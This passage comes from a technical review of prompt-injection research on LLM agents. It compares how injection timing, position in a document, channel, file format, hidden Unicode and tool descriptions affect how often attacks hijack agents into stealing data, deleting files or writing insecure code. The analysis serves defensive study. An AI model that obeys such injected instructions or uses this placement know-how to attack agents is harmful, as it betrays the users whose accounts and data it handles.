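Mou and colleagues' result suggests that injected text is most dangerous at the earliest point where the agent can read it. In *Mobile Probe*, a study of agents that operate phone apps, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a payload is most likely to succeed just before a consequential decision. They reason that most steps in a phone task are routine navigation, such as opening an app or scrolling, where a planted instruction is unlikely to change what the agent does.

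In a shopping task, the agent usually decides to pay near the end. The best moment for an attacker, close to that decision, would therefore be late, whether measured by step number or by share of the task done. In a task that starts with an approval, the best moment would be early. If Jin and colleagues are right, step number has no fixed relation to risk, and results from different tasks could differ on whether early or late injection is riskier without contradicting each other.

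They also point out that experimenters can't fully control the step at which an injection occurs. Two agents with the same phone task may take different routes, so one may reach a page at step 4, another at step 9 and a third never. Benchmarks that fix the payload to one point in one task record the third agent as safe without having tested it. Their system therefore tracks each agent's route and chooses the injection point from the pages the agent visits. They built 83 attack cases across 12 apps, and 47 of the cases require more than one app.

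On three types of agent, the system achieved a higher ASR than both human-written payloads and earlier automated methods adapted to phones. The gain could come from injecting close to a decision, but it could also come from the wording or from better exposure, because the system writes payloads to suit the page and revises them over several rounds. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would have to place the same payload on different pages that the agent is certain to read.

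A result from Cao and colleagues fits the idea that a payload works better near a decision, though it comes from changing the user's task, not the timing of the injection. On the email site, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that is replying is about to send something, and many of the attacks on that site also asked it to send something. The researchers attribute the gap to how closely the attacker's request resembles the user's. If they are right, a payload near a decision would work well only if it asked for the same kind of action the agent was about to take.

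Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied much longer distances in *MemHarmBench*, using agents that save notes in a permanent memory and use them in later sessions. They planted a rule in one session, removed its source, and put zero, two or four unrelated work sessions before the task in which the rule could matter. After four sessions, the share of cases in which the agent made the attacker's choice was 5 percentage points lower than with no gap, for both models tested. So a long distance did not remove the effect. But the rule was saved in a memory that the agent could consult again, which is different from a sentence left far back in the context of one long task.

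Wang and colleagues contrast this design with that of *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a web-agent benchmark from a separate team, which varied how much of the task the agent had completed before exposure. "Early" can therefore mean either that the agent had done little of the task before exposure or that many sessions passed between exposure and the decision. *MemHarmBench* cites *Who Pays the Price?* for its design and reports no results from that test.

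The modified Lisbon trips could be used for a cleaner experiment on distance within a single task. In two of the ten-step versions, the agent reads the hotel page at step 3, with 20% of the task done, but it writes to the colleague two steps later in one version and seven steps later in the other. An attack on the content of that message would test the effect of the five extra steps. Step number and share of the task done couldn't explain a difference in results, because both are the same when the agent reads the page. The agent would still have more text in its context when it wrote the later message, which could also affect the result.

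### Would guarding the first tool result be enough?

Of the 18 successful attacks in Rashidi's depth study, 12 (67%) came through the first tool result. Mou and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards in the first steps of a task, such as stricter checks on incoming text. The stronger claim that filtering the first tool result would remove most of the risk depends on several premises, most of which fail outside short tasks.

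The count is correct, but it is a share of the successes in one experiment. The agent read 19 payloads at all the later depths combined, about as many as at depth 1, and it obeyed 6 of the 19. Defenders can hardly ignore attacks that succeed nearly a third of the time when the agent reads them.

The argument also assumes that other tasks are as short as Rashidi's. If an agent reads 15 tool results, and a payload is equally likely to appear in any of them and equally likely to succeed wherever it appears, a perfect filter on the first result would stop only 1 in 15 successful attacks, or about 7%. If a payload in the first result were twice as likely to succeed as one anywhere else, the filter would stop 2 of every 16 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 12.5%. The argument would therefore fail for long tasks even with an early advantage of the size that the read-order experiment can't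 rule out.

An attacker who knows that the first result is filtered can try to place the payload in a source that the agent reads later. In Rashidi's data, moving the payload from depth 1 to depth 2 would have reduced the attacker's successes by two-thirds, mostly because the agent often stopped before it read the second result. An agent whose task required the second result would have had much less protection.

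Some attackers can't choose when in a task the agent reads their injection. Someone who can only email the user can't control whether the agent opens that email first or tenth, and text on a public page is read only when an agent visits. Cao and colleagues expect injections in practice to appear later more often, after the agent has moved through a few pages. In their test, late injections remained highly effective against both Claude models.

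The filter makes the most sense for an agent that mostly handles quick requests and can run only one check per task. In Rashidi's runs, the first result was the only one that the agent nearly always read. An operator can test whether this holds for another agent by logging how many results it reads in ordinary tasks with no attack.

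## Beginning, middle or end of a document or tool result

An attacker who can't choose when the agent reads a document can often still choose where in the document to put the payload. In the Lisbon trip, the planted sentence can open the hotel's web page or close it, and the agent reads it at step 3 either way. One way to measure position within the text is by the share of the document that comes before the payload:

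position = tokens before the payload ÷ tokens in the document

The value is near 0 for a payload at the start of the document and near 1 for one at the end, regardless of the injection step. A payload in the last line of the host's email comes late in the document but early in the task, because the agent opens the email first.

Suppose the email is 300 tokens long, the calendar 500, the hotel page 2,000 and the travel rules 4,000. When the agent writes to the colleague at step 5, the last line of the email is followed by 6,500 tokens of other documents, while the first line of the travel rules is followed by only about 4,000 tokens of document text. The sentence at the end of the email is therefore further back in the context than the one at the start of the travel rules.

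Position can also affect whether the agent reads the payload at all. An agent may open only the first lines of a long file, or a tool may cut off a long result, and the agent then never reads a payload at the end. A fair comparison of positions therefore needs the conditional ASR, which is the attack success rate among runs in which the agent read the payload.

### Three positions in three kinds of task

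Guo and colleagues report these conditional ASRs, with the payload's wording held fixed:

| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflows | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end ranks first in all three rows, and the paper describes it as consistently more effective. In coding, however, its lead over the start is a negligible 0.4 percentage points, or four extra hijacks for every thousand payloads read.

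The tool-use gap of 11.7 points is probably real, although the table doesn't include confidence intervals. With rates near 45%, a gap that large exceeds ordinary sampling error if the agent reads at least about 140 payloads at each position. The testbed's ten tasks and twelve attacker goals make 120 combinations, and the several sources in each task add more. Many of those runs share a task or a goal, though, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

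In the workflow testbed, the hijack rate is two and a half times as high with the injected text at the end as at the start, but the counts are small. If each combination of the ten tasks, five goals and four sources ran once, each position would have 200 runs, with about 5 hijacks at the start and 11 at the end. Fisher's exact test would then give a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference.

It isn't clear why the effect is large in tool use and absent in coding, because both the model and the kind of task differ between the two results. GPT-5.4 might be less sensitive to position than GPT-4o, or position might matter less in code and project files than in emails and reviews. The results for GPT-5.4 on the tool-use tasks don't settle the question, because it followed the payload too rarely there to show whether position matters.

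Injected text is still dangerous in other positions, even where it works clearly better at the end. If a defender screened only the last lines of every document, an attacker could put the payload in the middle and still hijack GPT-4o in about 40% of the runs in which it read the payload.

### Earlier position tests and long documents

Interest in position predates research on agents. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that language models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. BIPIA, an early benchmark for indirect injection by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023), tested payloads in all three positions and found the end most effective. Debenedetti and colleagues also reported that payloads in AgentDojo worked better at the end of tool results. But AgentDojo's payloads have preset places in particular documents, so comparing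 positions there also means comparing sources.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested positions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The benchmark has no agent. A model reads one document in a single pass and writes a paper review, a decision on a job applicant, a summary of an email thread or a code review. The payload is meant to alter that output, for example by getting the model to approve the code, so a successful attack does not make the model take an action with a tool. The position test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Each task has 100 synthetic documents.

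| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Position had by far the largest effect in code review. The model approved 13% of code changes with no payload, so the payload added about 40 percentage points to the approval rate at the front and 74 at the end. The CV screening results can't show whether position matters because every attack succeeded. For email, the gap of eight or nine points could easily be due to chance with 100 documents.

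Liu and colleagues also changed the kind of text around the payload when they moved it. In papers, they put it in the introduction, methodology or conclusion. In CVs, they put it under education, under work experience or in a footnote. For email, the middle position was inside an attachment. A model might treat a sentence in a conclusion differently from one in an introduction even if both were equally far from the end. The code-review test isolates the effect of position better because it used the first line, the middle and the last line of the code.

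Injections do not reliably show the dip in the middle that *Lost in the Middle* found. Across the seven rows of the two tables, the middle has the lowest rate only once, in coding, and by 1.5 points. However, *Lost in the Middle* tested whether a model could use information that a question called for, while an injection works only if the model acts on text that its user never asked about.

Attack success doesn't rise steadily from start to end in the tables either. A payload in the middle works about as well as one at the start in the tool-use testbed, and about as well as one at the end in the long documents. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that the start is never clearly the best place for a payload and is sometimes clearly worse than the end.

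*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 26,220 attack runs on undefended agents using 19 models, but its attacks barely vary in position. Of the 56 attacks, 50 put the payload after the existing text, five put it before and one replaces the text. None puts it in the middle, although the software allows this. Each attack also has its own goal, so comparing the five with the 50 would mostly compare goals.

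The average success rate in INFUSE, 19.6% as judged by an LLM, is therefore mostly a rate for payloads at the end of a text. The end position is also common in other benchmarks. The attack system in ToolHazard adds its payload after any existing content in a field, and LongPIBench's main email and code-review results for Llama-3.1-8B, 70% and 87%, match those for the end position. These figures are a sensible measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose the position, but they may overstate the risk from one who can't, such as a hotel guest who doesn't control where a site puts their review.

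### Fields within a tool response

A tool often returns a record with several fields, such as a booking's date, status and comments. Mou and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on which field carries the payload. They used the same style of attack throughout and put the payload in the last field that an outsider could write to, in the second-last, or in one chosen at random. Payloads in later fields succeeded more often. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't state them in its text.

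This test controls for exposure better than the same team's timing test. All the fields arrive in one tool response, so moving the payload between them shouldn't change the step at which it is injected, or the chance that the agent reads it unless the response is cut short. But the fields have different purposes. If the last one usually holds comments or notes, agents may obey a payload there more often because instructions are common in such fields, rather than because it comes last.

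Mou and colleagues found that payloads are more effective when the agent reads them early in the task, and also when they appear late in a tool response. A payload in the last field of the first tool result meets both conditions. The researchers tested timing and field order separately, so it is unknown whether such a payload gets both advantages.

Attacks also succeeded substantially more often when tool results were in free-form text than when they were in JSON or YAML, which label each field. Mou and colleagues suggest that a payload is easier to mistake for an instruction in free-form text because the text has no clear boundaries. JSON also puts closing punctuation after the last field, so a payload in that field is never the very last text in the tool result.

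### Does recency explain the advantage of the end?

Guo and colleagues suggest that a payload works better at the end because the model may give more weight to what it reads just before producing its next action.

If influence depends on distance, the last line of a document should lose its advantage over the first as more text follows. Just after the Lisbon agent opens the host's email, the last line is right before the agent's next action and the first line is 300 tokens back, so the last line should have a clear advantage. By step 5, when the agent writes to the colleague, the lines are 6,500 and 6,800 tokens back, and the advantage should be almost gone. The gap between start and end should also be wider in long documents than in short ones. If the agent fetches two documents together, the end of the first should lose its advantage because the second comes after it.

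The advantage may instead come from being at the end of the document itself. A payload in the last line has no sentence after it to draw the model back to the document's subject. People also tend to put requests at the end of an email, so a model may have learned to expect them there. If so, a payload at the end would keep its advantage after the agent had read other documents.

No experiment described here separates the two explanations, but several results bear on them:

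- **Other text may follow the "end".** Guo and colleagues defined the end relative to the source, and some of their sources are one review among several or the memo field of a bank transfer. Further reviews or transactions may come after such a payload in the same tool result. The tool-use testbed contains these sources and still shows the largest advantage for the end, but the published rates don't separate payloads with text after them from payloads without.
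- **Reading order made little difference.** Most successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in the workflow testbed planted a phishing notice in text that the agent wrote after consulting its sources. Recency predicts that a payload in the last source should do best in such a case. In the read-order experiment, it did no better than a payload in the first source, although there were too few hijacks to rule out a benefit from recency.
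- **Longer files were not clearly safer.** Across 15 coding files, Guo and colleagues found a weak tendency for payloads in longer files to succeed less often (a rank correlation of −0.34, with a p-value of 0.22). They pooled the three positions, so the figure can't show whether the gap between start and end widens with length.

The read-order experiment has the data for a more direct test, because it combined all four places in the reading order with all three positions. Guo and colleagues report results by order and by source separately, but not by order and position together. Each combination of order and position would have only 120 runs, or roughly six hijacks at a success rate of about 5%.

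Some defences also put text after the payload, though not to test recency. The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's task after the untrusted document, so the payload is no longer the last instruction the model reads. In LongPIBench it had almost no effect, lowering the attack success rate from 94% to 92% in code review and from 97% to 95% in email summary. Debenedetti and colleagues, by contrast, reported a clear drop when they repeated the user's request to GPT-4o in AgentDojo. Nguyen and colleagues reported a larger drop on a set of tasks where attacks had worked especially well. They told the agent at the start to follow only the user's request and repeated the rule after every tool result, and the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%.

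These results can't isolate the effect of distance, because the added text contains instructions for the model and also moves the payload further back. A cleaner test would add harmless text of the same length after the payload, or have the Lisbon agent fetch the hotel page and the travel rules in a single step and vary which comes first. If an injected sentence at the end of the hotel page hijacked the agent equally often in both orders, recency would be a poor explanation.

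### Where on a web page?

The position of injected text on a web page depends partly on how the agent reads the page. An agent that works from screenshots sees the top of the page first and may never scroll to the bottom. Other agents read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers also supply to screen readers. The tree puts the content in a single sequence, so a sidebar displayed beside the main text comes before or after it, and text in the middle of the screen may be near the end of what the agent reads.

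Places on a web page also differ in the kind of content they hold. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six popular sites and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link. Most of the sites had a single fixed place for the payload, so comparing sites can't show whether one place is more dangerous than another. To study location, the paper used four places on a copy of LinkedIn: a random post in the main feed, a post by the person the task concerns, that person's "About" section and the recommendations section.

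Besides their distance from the end of the page, these places differ in how likely the agent is to read them. An agent that needs to know someone's background has good reason to open the "About" section but may skip a random post. The "About" section also describes the person the user asked about, which could make an instruction there look more relevant to the task. A higher success rate in one place could come from either of these differences or from the order in which the agent reads the text.

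On a web page, a payload's relevance to the user's task may well matter more than its position. Korgul and colleagues found that a payload that referred to the task could succeed up to nearly six times as often as a generic one. They varied the payload's wording, not its position, but agents could also be easier to hijack from the parts of a page that are relevant to the task. An experimenter could check this by keeping the payload in place and varying whether the user's request names the section that contains it or a different one. If the riskiest position changed with the request, the page's layout would matter less than what the user had asked for.

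Guo and colleagues point out that an earlier study, *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025), compared injection positions only within a web page. A ranking of positions on one page doesn't carry over easily to another, because two pages may both have a top and a bottom but no sections in common.

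## Emails, web pages, files and chat messages compared

A channel is the kind of source that carries the payload. In the Lisbon trip, the host's email and the hotel's web page are two different channels.

Emails, web pages, files and chat messages differ in who can write them. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email, while the text on a hotel's web page comes mostly from the hotel, with some from guests who leave reviews and companies that buy adverts. The channels also differ in form, since an email is mostly free prose, a calendar entry has labelled fields, and a web page mixes its content with menus and prices. Requests are common in emails and group chats but would be odd in a table of room rates. Each channel also tends to come with its own tools. An agent that can read email can usually send it, so it needs only one extra call to obey an instruction to forward something.

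An experiment can measure the effect of a channel's label alone, or the combined effect of the label and everything that usually comes with it, such as the text's format, the agent's tools and the user's request. A company deciding which of its sources to guard first needs the combined effect, because these factors also vary between channels in real use. To find out whether the label itself makes a model treat emails differently from web pages, an experimenter would have to change only the label and keep the text and all the other factors the same. The studies compared below fall between these two designs and differ in which factors they hold fixed.

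### One payload in many sources

In the tool-use testbed of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the same payload at these rates (conditional ASR), depending on where it stood and what the attacker wanted:

| Source | Office goals | Slack goals | Banking goals | Travel goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and reviews | 64% | 62% | 55% | 61% |
| Local files and bank transactions | 48% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
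| Calendar entries | 49% | 40% | 42% | 37% |
| Email | 26% | 32% | 36% | 19% |
| Cloud drive | 50% | 25% | 13% | 28% |

Web pages and reviews rank first for every group of goals, but the order of the other channels varies more. The cloud drive ranks second for office goals, one of which is to delete a file from that drive, and last for banking goals.

The email row is based on a single message, a fake Facebook notification. The web row covers a fetched page, an advert on a restaurant's site and two customer reviews. A model might well respond differently to an automated notification than to a message from a colleague, so the email row is weak evidence about email in general.

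The ranking is also specific to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5.4 followed the payload too rarely in these tasks to allow a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the payload in 19.3% of the runs in which it read one. It was more susceptible to payloads in cloud documents and calendar entries than to those in web pages and reviews, which worked best on GPT-4o.

GPT-5.4 was easier to hijack in coding tasks. It followed payloads in the project's README and TODO files 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same payloads in code or data files. Averaged over the seven attacker goals, the rates were about 26% for the README, 18% for the TODO file, 10% for data files and 6% for code files.

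Most of that gap comes from two goals, getting the agent to save a list of the project's files and getting it to write a database function with a security hole. These succeeded 86% and 79% of the time from the README, compared with 30% and 28% from data files. Two other goals never succeeded from any of the four sources. The order was reversed for one goal, getting the agent to write a scholarship function that favours certain applicants, which succeeded 10% of the time from code files and never from the README.

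The README and TODO files had another advantage because the user began by telling the agent to skim the documentation. This in effect recommended the files, and the agent probably read them early. The researchers tested reading order with an office task, so the recommendation, the early reading or both could have affected the coding results.

That office task provides the fairest comparison of channels because it balanced the reading order. GPT-5.4's conditional ASR was 6.9% for a Slack message, 5.8% for a GitHub review comment, 4.1% for a Confluence page and 1.4% for a Jira ticket. The width of the interval around the Jira rate implies that the agent read only about 150 of the 360 Jira payloads and obeyed two. It read nearly all the Slack payloads and obeyed about 25. On those counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between Slack and Jira, though all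 the runs share one task. The differences among Slack, GitHub and Confluence could easily be due to chance.

### The trust region hypothesis

Guo and colleagues call these differences the trust region effect. They hypothesize that an agent implicitly trusts some parts of its environment more than others. For example, an agent might treat an instruction as more legitimate in a TODO file, which exists to tell its reader what to do, than in a data file, which exists to be processed.

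They acknowledge that they inferred trust from how often agents obeyed rather than measuring it directly, and they say that explaining the pattern would require studying the models' internal representations. Until someone does that, saying that the agent trusts the README more adds little to the finding that it obeys the README more often.

The hypothesis would be useful if it predicted results beyond the ones that suggested it. If GPT-5.4 trusted the README more than code files, injections in the README should hijack it more often whatever the attacker wants. They did not for the scholarship function, although that result may rest on few hijacks. Agents may instead obey an instruction when it resembles what they expect to find in that kind of source. A README could plausibly contain a request to list a project's files, while a rule about how a function should choose applicants is more likely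 to appear in the code.

A test of belief could separate the two explanations. An experimenter could put one version of a harmless fact in the README and a contradictory version in a data file, then ask the agent which is true. An agent that trusts the README more should usually believe it, even though neither file contains a request. If the agent's trust in each region is fairly fixed, developers might defend against injection by lowering that trust for sources that outsiders can edit. If obedience instead depends on how well the request suits the source, an attacker can adjust the request, so checks on the agent's actions would be more useful.

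### Group chat on live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, chat apps and files. They ran it on a virtual machine with working accounts that they controlled. They tested five models, each on 169 attack cases.

Attacks through email succeeded between 2% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6) and 20% of the time (GPT-5.3-Codex), while attacks through messages in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups succeeded in all 15 cases on every model. With only 15 cases, the true success rate for group messages could be as low as 80% (the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval), which is still far above the rate for email.

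Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenClaw's code. When the agent fetches an email, the program passes the text to the model as a tool result. When a member of a group chat mentions the agent, the program gives the message the same role as the owner's messages, even if the sender has never been authorised to talk to the agent privately. The model therefore receives the attacker's message as if it were the user's request. The chat cases also included no request from the owner, so the model had no legitimate task to do instead.

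The 100% result is serious for this deployment, but it is weak evidence of how models treat chat messages that they retrieve with a tool. The attack is arguably not indirect injection, because the attacker addresses the agent directly through a channel the program left open.

Attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in four out of four cases on four models and two out of four on Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases the harmful code ran as soon as the agent installed or imported the package, without the model having to obey any planted text, so these results do not belong in a ranking of injection channels.

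The other three channels are more comparable because Zhao and colleagues tested each with the same ten attack templates and five goals. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time through a to-do list stored as a local file, 9.2% through email and 4.0% through a public tutorial on GitHub's Gist service. The gap between the file and email is clearest for GLM-5, which was hijacked in 25 of 50 file cases and 3 of 50 email cases. GPT-5.3-Codex was hijacked in 17 file cases and 10 email cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

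However, the user's request differed between channels. For the file, the user told the agent to complete the items on the list in order, and the payload was the last item. For email, the user asked the agent to check the five latest messages and reply. An agent told to complete every item on a list has a better reason to follow an injected item than an agent answering email has to follow an instruction in a message.

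A user's request to follow the steps in a document is not enough by itself to get the agent hijacked. The user made the same kind of request in the Gist tests, and four of the five models never obeyed the payload. But the payload came after the tutorial had finished, often as a side note, so it was less clearly one of the steps.

### Where the rankings conflict

Four months later, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite order in *Divide and Inject*. Averaged over seven models, their attack succeeded in 69.8% of cases in the email setting, 59.3% in the GitHub one and 55.0% in the Slack one.

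The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. A dash means that the experiment did not include the channel.

| Experiment | Email | Web | Chat | Files or GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o, conditional ASR | 19–36% | 55–64%, with reviews | – | 38–48%, local files with bank transactions |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on one office task, conditional ASR | – | – | 6.9%, Slack | 5.8%, GitHub comment |
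| Zhao and colleagues, range over five models | 2–20% | 0–20%, Gist tutorial | 100%, group chats | 0–50%, to-do file |
| Lee and colleagues, their own attack | 69.8% | – | 55.0%, Slack | 59.3%, GitHub |
| Lee and colleagues, range over five other attacks | 1.6–37.0% | – | 0–18.5%, Slack | 13.8–50.8%, GitHub |

The conflict over chat is the easier one to explain, because the messages reached the agents by two different routes. In Lee and colleagues' study and in Guo and colleagues' office task, the agents retrieved Slack messages with a tool. In Zhao and colleagues' study, attackers sent messages that the program passed on as the user's own. Repeating the group-chat cases with the messages marked as tool results would show how much of the 100% comes from the role label.

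The results for email conflict mostly because the attacks differed. Lee and colleagues' attack splits the malicious instruction into fragments that the agent has to put together. They also ran five other attacks on the same models, with the same user tasks and attacker goals, and the ranking changed. Email came first under their own attack, but GitHub came first under all five others, usually by a wide margin, with email second and Slack last.

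They also measured success differently from Zhao and colleagues. Their system revised the payload for each case based on the agent's behaviour, using up to 129 trial runs, and a case counted as a success if this search produced a payload that worked. Their 69.8% is the share of email cases in which an attacker who could keep revising the payload eventually succeeded. The 2–20% in *LivePI* is the share of ready-made payloads that worked on one attempt. A channel could have a low success rate for single attempts and still have a high one when the attacker can revise the payload.

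### Which explanations can be checked?

The ranking of channels also depends on the attacker's goal. When the goal was stealing data, Lee and colleagues' own attack succeeded most often through email (79.4%), followed by Slack (63.5%) and GitHub (55.6%). When the goal was deleting data, GitHub led with 73.0%, compared with 63.5% for email. GitHub would therefore have ranked first in a study that tested mostly deletion and last in a study of data theft. Guo and colleagues' results for the cloud drive also vary with the goal, from 13% to 50%.

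The order also depends on the model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Slack was the most vulnerable of the three settings for Gemma-4-31B and Ministral-3-14B, though not on average. Each model had only 27 cases per setting, so small differences between settings for one model mean little, but Ministral's gap was wider, at 77.8% for Slack against 55.6% for email. Slack also overtook GitHub on average when the researchers doubled the filler text around the fragments. *Divide and Inject* tested seven models and *LivePI* tested five, with none in common, so a reader cannot compare the two papers on one model.

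The effects of tools and user tasks are much harder to check, because each of Lee and colleagues' settings has its own tools and its own three user tasks. If one of the three email tasks were easy to hijack, that alone could produce a good part of email's 10-point lead over GitHub. The published rates do not separate the effect of the channel from the effect of its tasks.

There is good evidence that the user's task can greatly affect whether an agent is hijacked. On the email site in VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues' agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 80 percentage points more often when the user asked for replies than when the user asked for a summary. That gap within a single channel is larger than any difference between two tool-read channels in the table. The benchmark's platforms are therefore hard to compare, because an agent does different jobs on an email site and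 on Messenger.

*INFUSE*, the large benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, removes the difference in tools by having agents do everything through a single command line, whether they are reading a file, contacting a website or installing a package. It places payloads in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and labels everything the agent reads with one of 12 source types. It also separates text that was already in place, such as a configuration file, from text that appears while the agent works, such as an error message. It can therefore test whether an agent gives more weight to output from its own commands.

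But the attacker's goal differs between attacks, and each attack fits only certain places, so a high success rate for configuration files, for example, might only mean that the attacks planted there had easier goals. Nguyen and colleagues treat the associations between sources and attack success as a reason to run controlled experiments, and do not claim that the source causes the difference.

They did test another possible cause of disagreement, the program that runs the model. They took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent program used in their main tests, and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of this drop would appear in any repeat, because they selected combinations that had already worked once and an agent does not behave identically each time. Still,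 changing the program could plausibly change the absolute rates in the table by a large factor. It is unknown whether it also changes the order of the channels.

The last possible explanation is exposure, meaning whether the agent read the injected text at all. Only Guo and colleagues report rates that account for it. Zhao and colleagues' requests sent the agent straight to the to-do file or the tutorial, so a failure to read the injected text is unlikely to explain the low Gist rate. An agent that checks five emails could more easily miss or skip one. Zhao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both recorded everything their agents read, so they could calculate how often agents were hijacked after reading the injected text, but readers can't calculate this from the published figures.

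A cleaner comparison could use the Lisbon trip. The user would ask the agent to read all four sources, in each of the 24 possible orders, and then write to the colleague. The same planted sentence would appear at the end of each source in turn, and the agent would have the same tools throughout. In half of the runs, the program would swap the labels, so that the text of the email arrived as a web page and vice versa. If the hijack rate followed the label, models would be reacting to the channel itself, whereas if it followed the text, they would be reacting to the form and content that usually come with a channel.

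### The format of the text

Format can matter even within one channel. Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often in free-form text than in JSON or YAML, so a developer could make a tool safer or more dangerous just by changing how it formats its results. If a study presents emails as prose and calendar entries as labelled fields, an apparent difference between the channels may be due to format.

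In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They delivered the same 35 attacker goals, each in 13 wordings, through 16 channels in two modes, making 455 runs per channel in each mode. In text mode, the agent received a plain-text version of the source. In file mode, the researchers built a real file of the right type, such as an HTML page or a spreadsheet, and a program extracted the text for the model. The table gives the attack success rates for some channels, with success judged by fixed rules.

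| Channel | As plain text | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |

Chat messages had the second-highest hijack rate of the 16 channels when presented as plain text, behind skill files, but the lowest when presented as files. The difference, about 43 hijacks versus 6, is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same model, goals and wordings, a comparison of chat and documents would therefore have found attacks more successful in chat if it used plain text, but more successful in documents if it used files.

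Hidden Unicode is text made of characters that a person looking at the file does not see. It is more a way of representing text than a channel, but it produced the largest effect in the study, with 116 successes in 455 runs as a file and none as plain text. It also accounts for all of the difference between file mode's overall success rate of 6.2% and text mode's 5.1%. The other 15 channels average about 4.9% as files and 5.4% as text.

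Ying and colleagues attribute the jump to how software reads and converts a file, which can determine whether the planted text reaches the model. The 0% in text mode might therefore mean that the text never reached the model, not that the model resisted it. Their records distinguish runs in which the text reached the model from those in which it did not, but the rates by channel do not, so the table cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

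The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, partly because an attack could count as a success without the agent taking any harmful action. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to produce a certain piece of text. When a language model judged the outcomes, those goals succeeded in 35.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for goals that required an action. The text-only goals therefore made up more than half of the successes under that judge.

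Each figure in the table covers 455 runs, of which 39 (8.6%) had text-only goals. Every web page, document and email rate is below 8.6%, so those successes could all have come from runs with text-only goals. Hidden Unicode succeeded in 116 runs, so at least 77 of its successes must have involved an action, such as a call to a simulated email or payment tool.

The figures come from one model in one framework, and the email row covers payloads in the headers, such as the subject line, while most other studies put them in the body. Even so, a team that tested its agent by pasting payloads into plain text would have recorded no successes for hidden Unicode and missed an attack that worked on the same agent about one time in four when it arrived in a real file.

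## Tool descriptions, skill files and other text that carries instructions

An agent uses most of what it reads only as information. The Lisbon agent, for example, looks up a check-in time on the hotel's web page, but nothing on that page is supposed to decide what it does next. Tool descriptions and skill files, however, are meant to direct the agent, and it would do its work badly if it ignored them. The description of its email tool covers what the tool does, which fields to fill in and sometimes when to use it. The employer might also supply a skill file, which is a set of reusable instructions for one kind of job, such as booking travel within company rules.

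An attacker who can edit text that carries instructions has an advantage, because the agent has good reason to follow the instructions it finds there. But fewer outsiders can write this kind of text than text that only informs. To change a tool description, an attacker usually has to publish a tool that the user installs or tamper with one already in use. Some files both inform and instruct, such as README and TODO files, and GPT-5.4 obeyed these more often than code or data files.

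A tool description is in the context at every step, so the agent is almost certain to see it, and the conditional ASR is almost the same as the ASR. The main exceptions are programs that load descriptions only when the agent needs them or remove some tools before the run. A description also has no single injection step. An experimenter can move the hotel page from step 1 to step 4, but the description is in the context at both steps.

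### The same payload in tool results and descriptions

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave AgentDojo agents tools that the attacker controlled. They added an identical payload to either a tool's output or its description, and kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the available tools and the success test the same. They ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four settings, for a total of 6,830 attacked runs.

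The gap was widest for GPT-4.1 in the Slack setting, where the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs (96%) through tool results and in 1 of 25 (4%) through descriptions. The table gives each model's average ASR over all four settings.

| Model | Through tool results | Through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27% |
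| Qwen3.5-Flash | 49% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 62% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 32% | 34% |
| Ministral-3B | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9% | 75% |

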